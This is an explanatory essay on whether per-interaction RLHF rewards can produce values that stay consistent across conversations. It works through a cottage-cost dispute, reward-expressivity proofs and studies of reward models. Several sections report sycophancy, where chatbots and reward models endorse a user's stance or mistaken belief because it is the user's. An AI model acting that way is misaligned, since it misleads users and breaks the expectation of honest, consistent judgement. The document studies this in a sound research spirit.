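# Does per-interaction reward prevent an AI from having coherent values across conversations?

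## What does a chatbot's training score, and what would coherent values be?

A large language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text, the prompt, one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are language models that companies have trained further to answer people. At each step the network gives every possible next token a probability, and the software draws one. The model is therefore a rule, called a policy, that gives each prompt a probability distribution over replies. The model's weights, billions of numbers that are the same for every user, determine this policy. Unless someone adds a memory system, nothing from one conversation carries over to the next.

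In much of the further training, the model produces something, a person or a program scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each score usually covers one reply, one conversation or one task, and rarely how well two conversations fit together. Can this kind of training produce commitments that hold from one conversation to the next, or does it favour whatever stance suits the person asking?

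### How companies train a chatbot

A chatbot is first pretrained on a vast, fixed collection of text, much of it from the web. An algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that each actual next token becomes more probable. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) calls this behaviour cloning, meaning that the model learns to reproduce what the writers did. Those writers disagreed about many things, so a pretrained model can continue a text in the voice of either side of an argument. The training objective does not single out one voice as the model's own.

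Reward training comes later. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out the recipe that became standard. Their team at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to sample prompts, and GPT-3, the company's language model of the time, learned to imitate them. The contractors then ranked replies, four to nine at a time, all to the same prompt. On these rankings the team trained a second network, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and a reply y and returns a single number r(x, y). The numbers have to predict the verdicts:

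P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two replies with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a reply that scores two points higher than its rival has an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. Both replies answer the same prompt, x. The contractors who ranked the replies did not judge whether a reply to one customer was consistent with a reply to another.

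Reinforcement learning, the general name for training by trial, error and reward, does the rest. The software draws a prompt at random, the model replies, the reward model scores the reply, and the weights shift. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, gives the quantity that the algorithm tries to make as large as possible:

average over prompts of [ r(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

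Here π is the policy in training and π₀ is the base policy, the model before this round of reward training. KL measures how much the two differ in the probabilities they give to replies, and a larger β keeps π closer to π₀. The average is taken over individual prompts, so no term in it includes two conversations.

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their method fits a model to the judgments of one group, mostly their contractors and researchers, and not to human values in general. The contractors who supplied the training data agreed with each other only about 73 per cent of the time. They hadn't written most of the prompts themselves, so they had to guess what the customer wanted.

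The judge can also be a model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a reward model for helpfulness. An earlier model compared each pair of replies four times, with the order shuffled, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner as training data. *Claude's Constitution*, by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), describes at length the character the company intends for its model Claude. Anthropic uses the document to make training examples and to rank responses, according to Azar (2026) in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*.

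Training recipes have grown more elaborate since 2022, and the leading companies do not publish theirs in full. Lambert describes pipelines from 2026 in which a developer trains separate specialist models, each with a good deal of reinforcement learning, and then trains one final model to learn from them all. Kimi K3, a Chinese open model, learned from nine such specialists. The finished chatbot's behaviour therefore comes from pretraining, imitation and reward together, and tracing a given habit to one of them takes some care.

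### One episode, one score

An episode, in what follows, is the stretch of behaviour that receives one training score. Its length depends on the kind of training.

In preference training of the kind Ouyang and colleagues used, an episode is one prompt and one reply. Their environment presents a random customer's prompt, scores the reply and ends the episode. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each pull has its own payout and doesn't affect the next. In a longer chat, the prompt can include earlier turns, but in the standard set-up the model's reply doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

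For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, a rule replaces the reward model. For each question, DeepSeek's software sampled 16 answers and tested each one by matching the final result against the known solution or by running the code. It then subtracted the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divided by the group's standard deviation. If four of the 16 are right and a right answer gets a reward of 1, the average is 0.25. Each right answer then scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the algorithm makes the right answers more likely in proportion to their score. This does not compare different conversations, because all 16 answers are attempts at the same question. Each answer's reward depends on that answer alone, and the group affects only how strongly the algorithm reinforces or discourages it.

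Agent tasks last much longer. The model might search files, write code, run it, read the error and try again over dozens of steps. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a paper on how to assign credit to such steps, describes the usual reward as sparse and terminal, meaning a single score for success or failure at the end. *Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) uses the same kind of reward for tool use and coding, and starts each episode with a newly drawn goal. Zhang and colleagues note that some developers add smaller rewards for progress along the way. An agent may fail the task and lose the reward if it contradicts at step 40 what it did at step 10, but it loses no reward for contradicting what it did in yesterday's task.

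A per-interaction reward depends only on what happens in one episode. Each of these kinds of training uses such a reward. *Two concepts of an "episode"*, by the philosopher Carlsmith, distinguishes two meanings of the word. A developer may call one chat an episode because the chat is a natural unit. An episode can also mean the span of time over which consequences actually affect the updates to the weights, and one has to look at the algorithm to find out how long that is. The two spans often coincide, but not always.

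### Ana, Ben and what consistency would mean

Ana and Ben booked a cottage for a weekend, and Ana paid the £400. Two days before, Ben accepted an extra shift at work and pulled out, so Ana went alone. Ben refuses to pay half. In separate chats, each gives the same model these facts and asks who was right. Suppose the model tells Ana that Ben owes her £200, and tells Ben that he owes nothing. Neither sees the other's chat. Both may be satisfied and, if the company asks for a rating, give a high one.

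The replies to Ana and Ben are inconsistent because their stances conflict. Differences in wording are not a problem, since random sampling alone would vary the sentences and a tactful reply to Ben would open differently from one to Ana. Cross-conversation consistency means taking compatible stances on the same matter in separate conversations, whoever asks and however they frame it. Askell and colleagues similarly want Claude's tone to adapt to the setting while its values stay fundamentally stable. In a post on Claude's character, Anthropic says it aims to train a model to be honest about the views it leans towards, even when the person it is talking to disagrees.

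A model that always sided with the person asking would follow a stable rule but still fail to meet the definition. The definition concerns the stances the model takes, and these would contradict one another. Consistency also doesn't guarantee a good answer. A model that told both Ana and Ben that Ana owed Ben £200 would be consistent, but its answer would be absurd.

Values are coherent when a model's stances are consistent across conversations, fit together as one ranking of outcomes or one set of principles, and guide its actions. A model can meet the first condition without meeting the second. It might tell everyone that a person who drops out of a shared cottage owes their share, and tell everyone that a person who drops out of a shared theatre box does not. If no difference between the cases explains the two verdicts, no single principle yields both. The model would fail the third condition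 if it had charge of Ana and Ben's joint account and moved money against its own verdict.

As Lambert points out, "value" means a numerical estimate of future reward in reinforcement learning but a moral or ethical principle in discussions of alignment, and researchers do not always say which they mean. The reward model's score, which differs from both, ranks replies by how much the raters would approve of them. Putting all the replies on one scale does not show that the chatbot has a ranking of its own.

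Keeping a promise differs from all of this because it needs memory. Suppose Ana asks the model to refuse if she later wants help with a cruel message to Ben, and the model agrees. If she opens a new chat at midnight and asks for the message, the model cannot honour the agreement without some record of it, however firm its principles. Askell and colleagues list the possible lack of persistent memory among the ways Claude differs from a human. The model needs no record to take the same stance with Ana as with Ben, because the same weights produce its replies to both.

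Consistency can be a disposition or a goal. A pocket calculator has only the disposition. It gives Ana and Ben the same product for 17 × 24 without aiming to agree with itself. A model with consistency as a goal would act to achieve it, for example by looking for a record of what it had told Ben before answering Ana, or by leaving notes for later conversations. That would be a beyond-episode motive, one that concerns what happens after or outside the episode being scored. Training on short episodes does not rule out such motives by definition. Carlsmith gives the example of a model that earns reward only for gold coins gathered within ten minutes and could still, in principle, learn to want coins for all time. But the disposition alone would be enough for Ana and Ben to get consistent answers, so a model's answers may agree even if training gives it no reason to pursue agreement.

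### When the answers ought to differ

Many differences between answers are appropriate. Suppose Ben mentions something that Ana left out: a friend of hers took his place and paid for it. It is now right to tell Ben that he owes nothing, even though it was right to tell Ana, on the facts she gave, that he owes her half. Both answers follow from the principle that people should cover the losses they cause. In real quarrels, each party usually tells the story their own way, so a fair test of consistency has to hold the facts fixed and change only who is asking or how they ask.

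The model can also perform a role or argue a side on request without contradicting itself. Ana may ask it to play Ben so that she can rehearse a difficult talk, or she and Ben may each ask for a letter putting their strongest case to a mutual friend. Askell and colleagues distinguish sincere assertions, which the speaker puts forward as true, from performative ones, which both sides know don't directly express the speaker's views. A persuasive essay written on request is performative, so it breaks no norm of honesty, and it doesn't count towards consistency because only sincere answers do.

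Askell and colleagues also suggest that Claude imagine a thousand different users sending the same message and look for the best reply to all of them, since its decisions about how to respond are more like policies than individual choices. That exercise considers only one message at a time. Ana and Ben send different messages about the same event, and the best reply to everyone who sends Ana's message could still conflict with the best reply to everyone who sends Ben's.

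### The argument against coherent values

The case that per-interaction reward rules out coherent values goes like this:

1. Training scores attach to single conversations, or to smaller or larger episodes that stand equally alone.
2. So nothing in training rewards agreement between conversations.
3. Raters favour replies that suit them.
4. What training does not reward, a model does not learn.
5. So coherent values cannot result from such training.

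In the quarrel example, the reply to Ana earns the same score whatever the model told Ben. Ana and Ben each like to hear that they are in the right. "Raters" here means users who click a thumbs-up, contractors who stand in for users, and reward models that predict what either would prefer. If raters favor replies that take the user's side, training would teach sycophancy, which is endorsing the user's stated or implied view because it is the user's.

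The conclusion follows from steps 2 and 4 without any claim about what raters like. In that version of the argument, nothing leads the model to give Ana and Ben the same verdict, so its verdicts might match or differ. Raters' preference for agreeable replies makes the charge more serious, because training would then push the two verdicts apart.

This argument conflates three claims: that per-interaction reward cannot reward consistency across conversations, that it discourages consistency, and that models trained on it are inconsistent. The first depends on the mathematics of the training objective. The second depends on what raters and reward models prefer, which may differ between a quarrel over money and an arithmetic problem. The third can only be settled by testing trained models. Even if the reward does not measure consistency between conversations, a model could still be consistent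 for some other reason, such as what it learned in pretraining.

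## Can a reward for single conversations ask for consistency?

Each score covers one conversation, so whoever scores the reply to Ana doesn't see the reply to Ben. Whether such scores can still favour a model that gives both of them the same verdict depends on which policies score highest, and a little algebra is enough to identify those policies.

### A separate problem for each prompt

Leave aside, for a moment, the penalty for moving away from the base policy. Training then tries to maximise the average reward:

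J(π) = Σₓ μ(x) · Σ_y π(y | x) · r(x, y)

Here μ(x) is how often prompt x comes up in training, π(y | x) is the probability that the policy answers x with y, and r(x, y) is the score for that reply. The policy's distribution over replies to Ana's message appears in only one term of the outer sum, and its distribution over replies to Ben's message appears in another, so changing what the model tells Ben doesn't change Ana's term. Choosing the highest-scoring reply to each prompt separately therefore gives the best policy.

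How often a prompt comes up doesn't change the best reply to it. If Ana's message is a thousand times as common as Ben's, the reward for replying to her counts a thousand times as much in the total, but the best reply to Ben is still the one that scores highest in his own chat.

The prompt can be more than a single question. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), a mathematical study of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), lets the prompt x stand for a whole dialogue so far, and the algebra stays the same. The algebra also stays the same for an agent task if x is the task and the response y is everything the agent does in it.

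The penalty, β · KL(π ‖ π₀), is also an average over prompts, so the problem still splits when it is put back. For each prompt, exactly one distribution is best:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The new probability of a reply is its base probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible replies to x, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues use the same formula, but their β is the reciprocal of this one and measures how strongly training pushes toward higher reward, so they multiply the base probability by exp(β × reward).

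Tomihari and Sato (2026), in *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation*, give a short proof. For a single prompt, the quantity to maximise is the average reward minus the penalty, and some rearranging turns it into

−β · KL(π ‖ π*) + β · log Z(x)

The second part doesn't depend on the policy. KL is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the whole expression is highest when π equals π*. Tomihari and Sato describe the full objective as an average of "decoupled per-x objectives", so maximizing each one separately maximizes the average.

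Suppose the base policy sides with Ben in one in ten of his chats, siding with him scores 0.2 more than siding with Ana, and β is 0.1. The odds of siding with Ben start at 1 to 9. Training multiplies them by exp(0.2 / 0.1), about 7.4, which raises the probability from 10 per cent to 45 per cent. With β at 0.05, the factor is about 55 and the probability rises to 86 per cent. The calculation uses only β and the base policy's habits and the scores in Ben's chat, so the result doesn't depend on what the model told Ana.

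*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces the formula to work in control theory by Kappen in 2005 and Todorov in 2007, and notes that researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it.

### Either side, but the same one

Suppose a developer has no opinion about the cottage and only wants the two verdicts to match. The model may tell both Ana and Ben that Ana is right, or tell both that Ben is right. The developer needs a score for single conversations that makes both of these policies optimal and any inconsistent policy worse.

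No such score exists. Suppose "always side with Ana" and "always side with Ben" are both optimal. Then each policy must give a best reply to both Ana's message and Ben's, since otherwise a better reply to one of them would raise the total. So in each chat, siding with Ana and siding with Ben are both best replies. A model that sides with Ana in her chat and with Ben in his therefore gives a best reply both times, so it is optimal too. The same is true of a model that tells each of them that the other is right.

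A small identity makes the same point. Write J(A, B) for the total score of a model that sides with Ana in her chat and with Ben in his, and the other three totals in the same way. Each total is a score from Ana's chat plus a score from Ben's, so whatever the scores are,

J(A, A) + J(B, B) = J(A, B) + J(B, A)

This also rules out a compromise in which the two consistent policies don't tie but each still beats both inconsistent ones, because the left-hand side would then be larger than the right.

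As the number of conversations grows, a smaller share of the possible sets of verdicts is consistent. If ten people describe the same quarrel in ten different ways and the model can give each of them one of two verdicts, it can answer them in 1,024 ways, only two of which are consistent. A reward that scores each conversation separately can make both of these optimal only by giving either verdict the top score in every conversation, which makes all 1,024 optimal.

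Disagreement among raters can produce this kind of tie even when every rater is consistent. One rater might give 1 point to any reply that sides with Ana, whoever is asking, and 0 to any other reply, while a second rater does the same for Ben. If each supplies half the ratings, every verdict earns 0.5 on average, so all four policies tie and a consistent model has no advantage.

The penalty doesn't help here. When all the scores tie, the formula for π* returns the base policy unchanged. The software draws each reply separately, so the reply to Ben can't depend on the reply to Ana. If the base policy sides with Ana 90 per cent of the time in both chats, the verdicts match 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If it is evenly split, they match half the time.

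### The same obstacle in robotics and logic

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove a general version of this result. A Markovian reward depends only on the current situation and the action taken in it (and perhaps on the situation that follows). For a set of policies to be the complete set of optimal policies under some Markovian reward, each situation must have its own list of best actions, and the set must contain every policy that always picks from those lists. "Always go in the same direction" fails this test. Suppose a designer wants a robot to follow that rule and would be equally happy with north or east. Any reward that makes both policies optimal also makes it optimal to go north in some places and east in others.

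Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had used almost the same example in its smallest form, with two situations, two actions, and the instruction to take each action in exactly one situation. This pattern is called exclusive or (XOR). The quarrel also fits it if the possible replies are "you are right" and "you are wrong", because a consistent model says "you are right" to exactly one of Ana and Ben. Abel and colleagues prove that making the two acceptable policies optimal also makes the other two optimal, and that changing how one situation leads to the other, or how much later rewards count, doesn't help.

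XOR is not unusual in having no suitable reward. Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that finds a suitable reward for a given task or reports that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, most with four situations and three actions. Under nearly every setting they tried, some of the tasks had no suitable reward. The share of tasks with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies differed more from each other. "Always side with Ana" and "always side with Ben" differ in every conversation, so they are as different as two policies can be.

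The robot makes all its moves in a single run, and the difficulty arises because its reward depends only on the current step. Its designer could avoid this by scoring the whole run, though that would make the learning problem harder. For a chatbot, a score for the whole conversation is already the equivalent of a score for the whole run, but it doesn't solve the problem because the conversation with Ana doesn't contain the verdict that Ben received.

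Consistency between conversations is what researchers who verify software call a "hyperproperty", a requirement that concerns several runs of a program together. It requires the verdicts to match in every pair of conversations about the same facts. *HypRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) trains agents to meet hyperproperties. In its example, a firefighter and a medic cross a burning grid and must stay within two cells of each other. The firefighter's path alone is enough to check that he never enters a burning cell, but checking the distance between the two takes both paths. *HypRL* computes its reward from several paths at once. A developer could likewise compute a score from pairs of conversations, but that would no longer be a per-interaction reward.

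*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways of telling an agent what to do. One gives each run a score, which can be based on anything in the run, and averages the scores. A per-interaction reward does the same with conversations. Another scores the whole policy, and that score could be the probability that Ana and Ben get the same verdict. Subramani and colleagues suspect that no algorithm can handle the most expressive methods in general, but matching two verdicts requires far less than full generality.

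Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, describe a result from Bowling and colleagues (2023) on exactly which preferences a Markovian reward can represent. It can represent a preference between policies if and only if the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms of rational choice under uncertainty, plus a fifth about timing. One of the four, independence, requires that someone who prefers one outcome to another still prefers it when each is mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

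Wanting a model to give the same verdict in different conversations violates independence if each outcome is a single conversation. Someone who wants this prefers the model to tell Ana she is right if it tells Ben he is right, and to tell her she is wrong if it tells him he is wrong. Their preference about Ana's conversation reverses depending on what happens in Ben's, which independence forbids. The wish isn't irrational, though, because it concerns pairs of conversations and satisfies independence when each outcome is a pair.

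### What a score for single conversations can select

Suppose the developer takes a side. In both chats, a reply that says Ana is right earns 1 point and any other reply earns 0. The model that tells both Ana and Ben that Ana is right scores 2, the two inconsistent models score 1 each, and the model that always sides with Ben scores 0, so the only optimal policy is now a consistent one.

In general, suppose one verdict scores strictly higher than every alternative in every conversation about some matter. That verdict is then the only best reply to each of those prompts, so the only optimal policy gives it every time. Skalse and Abate use a more general construction. They pick an action for each situation, give it a reward of 0 and give every other action −1. This can make any policy without randomness the unique optimum, including an inconsistent one. For example, it could produce a model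 that agrees with Ana on weekdays and with Ben at weekends, provided the prompt includes the date.

With the penalty, training makes the favoured verdict more likely but not certain. Suppose the base policy sides with Ana in 30 per cent of Ben's chats, doing so scores 1 point higher, and β is 0.2. The formula raises that share to about 98 per cent.

A per-interaction reward can therefore train an AI to hold a particular view with everyone, but only if someone first chooses that view and the scores in each conversation favour it. The reward cannot select for consistency across conversations while leaving open which view the AI holds.

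The product of 17 × 24 is 408 whoever asks, so a program that rewards only the correct answer will produce agreement between conversations without comparing them. If Ana and Ben ask in separate chats about their quarrel over money, the raters, or whoever writes their instructions, must choose which verdict to reward. They can favour "Each of you has a point" in both chats as easily as a verdict for Ana or for Ben.

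Coherent values also require agreement between different cases, and the same limit applies there. A grader that scores the shared cottage and the shared theatre box separately can favour "whoever drops out still pays" for both, or "whoever drops out owes nothing" for both. But it cannot favour treating the two cases alike without favouring a particular rule.

Step 2 of the argument against coherent values, that nothing in training rewards agreement between conversations, is literally true but misleading. No score depends on whether two verdicts agree, but if the same verdict scores highest in every conversation, the highest-scoring model will give it to everyone.

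### When truth and agreement compete

In practice a score often mixes several criteria. Suppose Ana is in the right, and each reply earns 0.6 for siding with the user and 0.4 for giving the right verdict. Telling Ana she is right does both, so it earns 1.0. No reply to Ben can do both, so telling him he is right earns 0.6 and telling him the truth earns 0.4.

| Verdict given to Ana | Verdict given to Ben | Ana's chat | Ben's chat | Total |
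|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is right | Ben is right | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Ana is right | Ana is right | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| Ben is right | Ben is right | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Ben is right | Ana is right | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The model that sides with each narrator scores 1.6, and the consistent, truthful model scores 1.4, even though every score includes a reward for the truth. The two models score the same with Ana, but the truthful one scores 0.2 lower with Ben. The identity from earlier still holds, since the two consistent rows add up to 2.0, as do the two inconsistent rows.

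If the weights are swapped, so that siding with the narrator earns 0.4 and the right verdict earns 0.6, the truthful model now scores 1.6 and the flatterer 1.4. The two tie when the weights are equal. If there is no penalty, the optimal model always gives Ben the higher-scoring verdict, whether it leads by 0.01 or 0.2.

The penalty makes the change gradual. Suppose we keep the original weights, set β to 0.1, and start from a base policy that says Ana is right nine times out of ten, whoever asks. In Ana's chat, the lead of 1.0 makes the model side with her practically every time. In Ben's chat, the lead of 0.2 raises the probability of siding with him from 10 to 45 per cent, as calculated earlier. Training therefore reduces how often the two verdicts match from 82 per cent of the time to about 55 per cent.

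Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several such aims only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. A developer therefore can't rely on another way of combining the two aims, such as judging a policy on whichever it does worse at. If each conversation is scored separately, the developer can choose the weights, but the truthful verdict still has to earn the higher score within Ben's chat. The figures of 0.6 and 0.4 are invented, and it would take experiments to find out whether real raters put that much weight on agreement.

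### What the proofs assume

These results assume that the reply to each prompt can be chosen independently, so the developer could change the reply to Ben without changing the reply to Ana. Shapira and colleagues call this an idealised problem, and say that practical algorithms approximate its solution when they run for long enough on a flexible enough model. In a real network, the same weights produce every reply, so an update made for Ana's chat can also change the reply to Ben.

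The proofs also assume that the model has no memory. If the software put a record of Ana's chat into Ben's prompt, both verdicts would be in one episode, and a rater who read the whole episode could give the model a lower score for contradicting itself.

Another assumption is that the score for a reply doesn't depend on how the model behaves elsewhere. But Abel and colleagues cite a finding by MacGlashan and colleagues that the rewards human trainers give tend to depend on the learner's whole policy. For example, a rater who has watched a model flatter people all week may start to score flattery lower. That would be a weak form of comparison between conversations, which the definition of a per-interaction reward excludes.

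The objective puts no constraint on replies to prompts that never come up in training, because μ(x) is zero for them. A chatbot in use mostly gets such prompts, since people rarely describe a quarrel in exactly the same words. Its answers to them depend on how training on other prompts carries over.

Abel and colleagues also set aside how reward affects the process of learning. This matters most when policies tie. A score that gives all four policies in the quarrel the same total doesn't favor the consistent ones, but it doesn't push a model away from them either. A model that already tells everyone that Ben should pay his half can keep doing so without lowering its score.

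## When does training reward siding with whoever is asking?

Step 3 of the argument against coherent values holds that raters favour replies that suit them, which would lead the AI to give Ana and Ben different verdicts. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models tend to echo the user's views and that larger models do it more. That trend with size depends on the setting, according to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models fail. Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that replies matching the user's beliefs were more likely to be preferred in comparisons, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues worked out when reward training increases sycophancy and when it reduces it.

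### From reward to behaviour

Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if the reply endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. Write s for 1/β, so that a larger s means stronger training and the best policy weights each reply by exp(s · r). The first theorem that Shapira and colleagues prove gives the change in the probability of agreeing:

change = Cov(A, exp(s · r)) / Z

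Here the covariance is over replies drawn from the base policy, and Z is the average of exp(s · r) over the same replies. Agreement becomes more common exactly when agreeing replies tend to carry the larger weights. Because A is either 0 or 1, the formula can also take this form:

change = p(1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

The base policy agrees with probability p, m₁ is the average of exp(s · r) among agreeing replies, and m₀ is the same average among corrections.

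Suppose every agreeing reply scores 1 more than every correction. Training then multiplies the odds of agreeing by exp(s), with these results:

| Agreement before training | After training, s = 1 | After training, s = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% |
| 30% | 54% | 76% |
| 2% | 5% | 13% |

The same reward raises the rate of agreeing replies by 46 percentage points when the base rate is 30 per cent, but by only 11 when it is 2 per cent. The factor p(1 − p) explains most of the difference. It is 0.21 for the less certain model and about 0.02 for the confident one, which seldom produces an agreeing reply for training to reinforce. The confident model still drifts, but more slowly, and at s = 3.9 its rate would rise from 2 per cent to about 50 per cent.

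Training therefore makes the verdicts given to Ana and Ben conflict most easily when the base policy doesn't strongly favour either of them. If the base policy is evenly split on the quarrel, a lead of 1 for siding with the user, at s = 2, cuts matching verdicts from 50 to 21 per cent. If 98 per cent of the base policy's verdicts favour Ana, whoever asks, the same training cuts matching verdicts only from 96 to 87 per cent.

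When training is weak, exp(s · r) is close to 1 + s · r, and the change in the rate of agreement is roughly s · p(1 − p) times the difference between the average reward for agreeing and the average reward for correcting. The direction then depends only on which average is higher. Strong training can reverse it, because the exponential gives so much weight to the few highest-scoring replies. Suppose agreement always scores 1, while 99 corrections in 100 score 0 and the other scores 5. Agreement has the higher average, and at s = 1 its rate rises from 30 per cent to 32 per cent. At s = 2 it instead falls from 30 per cent to about 1 per cent, because the rare high-scoring corrections get so much more weight. A few very high-scoring flattering replies could likewise increase agreement even when corrections have the higher average.

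### From raters to reward

A reward model can learn to score agreeing replies above corrections, or below them, only from raters' comparisons between the two. Under the standard formula for preferences, the difference between two scores is the log-odds that raters prefer the first reply. If raters choose the agreeing reply 73 per cent of the time, for example, the model learns to score it 1 point higher. Shapira and colleagues prove that the average reward is higher for agreement than for correction exactly when these log-odds, averaged over such pairs, are positive. This assumes that the formula fits the raters' choices. If it fits only roughly, the result still holds as long as the raters' bias is large compared with the error.

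Training can make a model agree with users less often even when agreeing replies win most comparisons with corrections. Suppose nine in ten agreeing replies beat a correction 60 per cent of the time, and the tenth is so fawning that it wins only 1 per cent of the time. Agreeing replies win 54 per cent of comparisons overall, but their average log-odds of winning are slightly negative, so weak training would reduce agreement.

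A mild bias can still have a large effect if training is strong enough. Raters who prefer agreement 60 per cent of the time produce a lead of only 0.41, but at s = 5 that lead raises the rate of agreement from a base of 30 per cent to about 76 per cent.

The bias in this theory is a preference for whatever stance the prompt conveys, not for a particular political or moral position. It can therefore be positive for prompts on both sides of the same issue, and collecting equal numbers of prompts from each side would not remove it.

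### How often scores lean towards the user

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreeing with a user's mistake. They used factual questions with a mistaken hint from the user, such as whether muscle can turn into fat ("I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure"). For each prompt, they generated 64 replies under an instruction to support the user and 64 under an instruction to be accurate, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts. On the rest, the corrections scored at least as well, so even these models do not always favour agreement.

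They then tested whether the leaning predicts behaviour. A different model produced several replies to each prompt, and the software kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement more common where the reward leaned towards agreement, and rarer where it leaned towards correction. The second model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than before it. The main weakness is that the two instructions may have changed the tone of the replies as well as their content, so some of the measured leaning could reflect the encouraging style of some replies.

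The reward models in that study were small, but newer ones have the same fault. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking. They kept only questions on which the reward model scored the right answer highest when the user offered no opinion, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. With the suggestion added, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24 to 63 per cent of cases. Fein and colleagues also tried to remove the bias by finding and deleting a direction in the network's internal activity that tracked agreement. This worked for simpler faults, such as length bias, but it couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without other losses, such as less agreement with right ones.

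Human judgments are less one-sided than this might suggest. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how far the replies in three collections of human comparisons validated the user. In all three, people preferred the more validating reply more often than the less validating one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points of all comparisons in HH-RLHF, where crowdworkers judged replies as if they had written the requests, 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values. Ties in validation were the most common result in all three collections, and the gap was often largest where the user was right.

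On moral and interpersonal claims that the graders classed as invalid, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. On contested claims of the same type, which include many quarrels over money, it was 19.6, 14.7 and 3.3 respectively. Whether raters reward siding with the user therefore depends a good deal on who the raters are and what the company asks them to judge.

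An experiment with people's own disputes found a pattern similar to that in the Chatbot Arena votes. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real past conflict with a chatbot that either tended to endorse what they had done or did not. Those who used the endorsing version rated its replies about 9 per cent higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A company that trained a chatbot on those ratings would be rewarding it for endorsing what users had done.

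An AI judge that replaces human raters can still reward siding with the user, depending on the instructions people write for it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a model to write grading rubrics for 20 attractive values, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small model under each rubric and under its opposite. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9 per cent under the rubrics that stressed the values and 36.9 per cent under their opposites. The researchers had picked these values because the values seemed likely to cause trouble. When they tested 20 values chosen at random, some raised agreement and others lowered it.

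### When raters disagree with each other

Training can also make a model's stances diverge when no rater wants to please anyone. Suppose people in one town think a guest who cancels should pay, and people in another think the host should bear the risk. All of them rate replies by their own honest view. When comparing the two verdicts, raters from the first town choose "the guest pays" 90 per cent of the time, and raters from the second choose it 20 per cent of the time. The first town supplies 60 per cent of the ratings.

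If nothing in the prompts shows which town a user comes from, the reward model has to give each reply the same score for all users. "The guest pays" wins 62 per cent of all comparisons, and its score is about 0.5 higher in every chat. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove a general version of this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. When something that affects the ratings is missing from the data, the learned reward ranks replies by their Borda count, which is the average probability of beating another reply. The highest-scoring verdict is therefore the same for everyone, though it may go against the minority's view.

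Suppose users rate their own chats and their prompts reveal which town they live in. "The guest pays" leads by 2.2 in one town and trails by 1.4 in the other, so the best-scoring verdict depends on the user's town. This happens only if the clue in the prompt also predicts who will rate the chat. If the company sent every chat to a mixed panel from both towns, the clue would not predict who rates it, and one verdict would again score highest everywhere.

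Shapira and colleagues suggest that some apparent flattery arises in a similar way. A rater who shares the user's mistaken belief will prefer a reply that endorses it, because it looks right to them. They conjecture that training produces more sycophancy when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. The large gap on invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena fits that conjecture, though the three collections also differ in other ways.

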